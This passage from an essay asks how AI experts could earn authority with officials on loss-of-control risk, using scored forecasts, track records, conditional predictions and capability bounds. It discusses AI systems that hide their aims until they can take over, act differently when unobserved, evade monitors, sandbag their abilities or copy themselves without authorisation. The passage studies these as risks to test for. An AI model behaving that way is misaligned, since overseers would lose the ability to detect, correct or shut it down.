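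The other reader imagined two levels of ability. Above level X, AI systems with hidden aims can reliably conceal them, and above a much higher level, Y, they can take over. Researchers could then study hidden aims only in systems below X, which may differ in important ways from the systems that stay hidden. Every improvement in the methods would also be ambiguous, because a system that stops misbehaving may have become either safer or better at hiding.

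Barak replied that the first example assumes a single system that cares only about taking over. In practice, he argued, there would be many copies from several companies, and some might get caught even if all of them had judged their chances correctly. He also thought it unlikely that one generation of systems would have hidden aims, care about nothing but a takeover, identify with its successors and wait for a later one to act. Another commenter, who had worked with him on a paper about AI systems with hidden aims, disagreed and expected the rate of visible misbehaviour to fall to zero and everyone to mistake that for progress.

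The July incident is some evidence for Barak's view. The agents failed conspicuously, well short of a catastrophe, and seldom tried to hide from people. The incident also supports his worry about explaining failures away, since OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual activity in June and decided they did not need to stop it. But it cannot show how a system much better at concealment would behave.

### Predictions that people can score

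Experts can make the dispute easier to judge by registering predictions about the next few generations. Suppose that a group that fears loss of control and a group that does not each publish probabilities for ten independent events, such as whether the next leading model will break a certain rule more often when it believes nobody is watching. The worried group gives each event a 60% chance and the sceptics give each 30%. If seven of the ten occur, the result favours the worried group by

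(0.6/0.3)^7 × (0.4/0.7)^3,

or about 24 to one. An official could see this within a few years and without understanding the models.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting more of them. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If superhuman persuasion did appear, it would count against their view that people can keep control of AI fairly easily.

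Such predictions are harder to score than to make. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss an experiment in which an AI model tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. They think this showed little about persuading people to do something dangerous, because people often give to charity anyway. That is reasonable, but it means an AI system could become extremely good at raising money and people could still disagree about whether the prediction had failed. To settle this, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to say in advance how much a listener must lose for the persuasion to count.

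A precise definition can cause the opposite problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people gave a 96% chance that AI would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought that passing exams would show very little about AI's effects. Experts will therefore gain more useful authority by predicting behaviour that both sides consider relevant, even if it is harder to measure.

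### How far a record carries

Suppose that an expert does build up a good record on existing systems. An official then has to decide how far to trust the same expert about the first system that could overpower humanity. Let r be the share of the expert's past claims that were right, q the probability that the same methods still work above the threshold, and b the chance that the expert would be right there if they do not. Then

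P(right above the threshold) = q × r + (1 − q) × b.

For a yes-or-no claim, b might be 0.5, the same as a coin toss. If the expert has been right 90% of the time (r = 0.9) and q is 0.3, the expert has a 62% chance of being right. Even a perfect record would raise that only to 65%. Somebody who agrees with Barak might put q at 0.9, which would give the expert with the 90% record an 86% chance. More successes with weaker systems raise r, but the two sides mostly disagree about q.

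People often generalise successfully to new conditions. One reader of Barak's post pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though nobody has tried that particular machine there. But moving to Australia gives a machine no new reason to misbehave, while an AI system that becomes able to overpower people may gain one.

Researchers can gather some evidence about q. If a method keeps working through several large increases in AI ability, including in models that wrongly believe they have a chance to escape, it is more likely to work again. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that such evidence never directly tests the last step, but that does not mean q stays near zero.

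Barak asked whether any evidence from current AI would change his critics' expectations. One commenter suggested almost complete success in preventing the failures that companies already say they can control, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, an early and very simple language model. The commenter added that probably neither would change their overall view. Experts cannot earn authority through results if no result they could get would change their main conclusion, and this applies equally to optimists who treat each new incident as a special case.

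*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests replacing the single large step with many small ones. In its proposal, an AI system about as capable as people would first build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust. It might use the training methods people had used on it, or invent better ones, and it might find an AI mind easier to interpret than people do. Each step would then look like one that had already succeeded. But small chances of failure would accumulate over the steps, as they do over releases. Officials would also come to depend on one AI system's assurance about the next, which would be even harder for them to check than a human expert's.

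### Three meanings of "permanent"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "permanent", which can describe at least three limits.

To say that a risk cannot be observed before it happens may mean that nobody can observe the final event in advance. This is true of loss of control and of everything else that has not happened yet, so the limit is permanent. But it does not by itself prevent experts from having authority. People have good reason to trust astronomers about the eclipse of 2130, which nobody has observed.

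Experts can build a track record on some claims related to loss of control. They can predict what the next models will be able to do, how those models will behave in particular conditions and which safeguards will fail, and outsiders can compare the predictions with what happens.

The argument does not show that experts will never influence governments, because influence depends on much more than verification. The scientists who warned about mirror life have gained official attention for a danger that nobody has seen. Measles experts have lost influence over vaccination in the United States, although almost all their claims are easy to check.

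The argument therefore establishes only the first meaning. Yudkowsky and Soares add that nobody can directly test whether a record still holds past the threshold until a failure could be fatal. This point is important, but it doesn't establish the second meaning. Without a direct test, experts would need a theory confirmed in other ways to judge whether the record holds. They have no such theory now, but nobody has shown that they never will.

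Weinberg thought that such limits might move. In *The Attack on Science from the Sociology of Knowledge* (1986), part of his chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, he wrote that the boundary between science and trans-science perhaps "recedes toward events of lower frequency" as science progresses. This supports optimism about AI only modestly, because he hedged the claim and was thinking of rare events, for which more data and better instruments help. Loss of control also involves a system that does not exist yet and may behave differently when people test it.

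He also cited the physicist Harvey Brooks, who often pointed out that nobody can prove an event impossible unless a law of nature forbids it. Perpetual motion, for example, is impossible because it would violate the laws of thermodynamics. No known law forbids an AI system from escaping human control, so experts who say that it can never happen are claiming more than they can show, and that limit may well be permanent.

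### Claims that can still earn authority

According to Weinberg, one sign that a question belongs to science is that people with opposite interests accept the same answer. In the 1980s, Soviet and American scientists might disagree about whether missile defence would work, but they agreed on the cross section of uranium-235, a measure of how readily its nuclei react. Such agreement gives an outsider some reason to trust the result. AI experts can make several kinds of claim that could win similar agreement.

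Conditional predictions are one way for experts to earn authority. The two groups who disagree about nuclear winter get similar cooling when they assume the same amount of soot at the same height, so an official can trust them on how soot affects temperature while doubting what either says about the soot itself. An AI researcher could predict that if a company trains a model to avoid a certain monitor, the model will also hide its actions from other monitors. People on both sides could agree on the experiment beforehand and repeat it on each new generation of models. A successful prediction would give the researcher authority on that effect of the training, but not on whether any company will train a model that way.

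Experts can also show that a safety test is inadequate, and one clear counterexample may be enough. One team could train a model to have a harmful habit and give it to a second team that does not know what the habit is. If the second team's usual tests miss it six times in ten, those tests cannot support a confident claim that a model has no such habit. People can understand that result without settling the probability of extinction. In a less formal example from Häggström, people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for many months after its release in 2023, so the testing before release had not found everything.

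Such a finding removes a reason for thinking a model safe, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous. What a government does next depends on whether developers have to show that a model is safe or others have to show that it is dangerous. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a model's risk is small before they deploy it. If a government adopted that rule, experts who could find flaws in safety tests would have considerable authority without having to predict a catastrophe.

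A third possibility is to set bounds on a model's abilities. If a model completes a difficult task without cheating, researchers know that it has at least that much ability. A model that hides its abilities can only make this lower bound too low. Upper bounds are less secure, since a model that fails may be pretending or may need better tools. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 said that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and called for further research. The hedge was appropriate, and the bound applied only to GPT-4.

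Weinberg advised regulators to use bounds where scientists can supply them, and to act on the uncertainty instead of asking for more precision than science can offer. Where the range is so wide that it is meaningless, he thought they should change the question so that regulation does not depend on an answer nobody can give. Most ranges for the probability of losing control of AI are that wide. A regulator could instead ask whether a company would notice within an hour if one of its models started an unauthorised copy of itself, and whether staff could shut the copy down. Experts could test this with an unannounced drill, using a harmless program, while the regulator watches.
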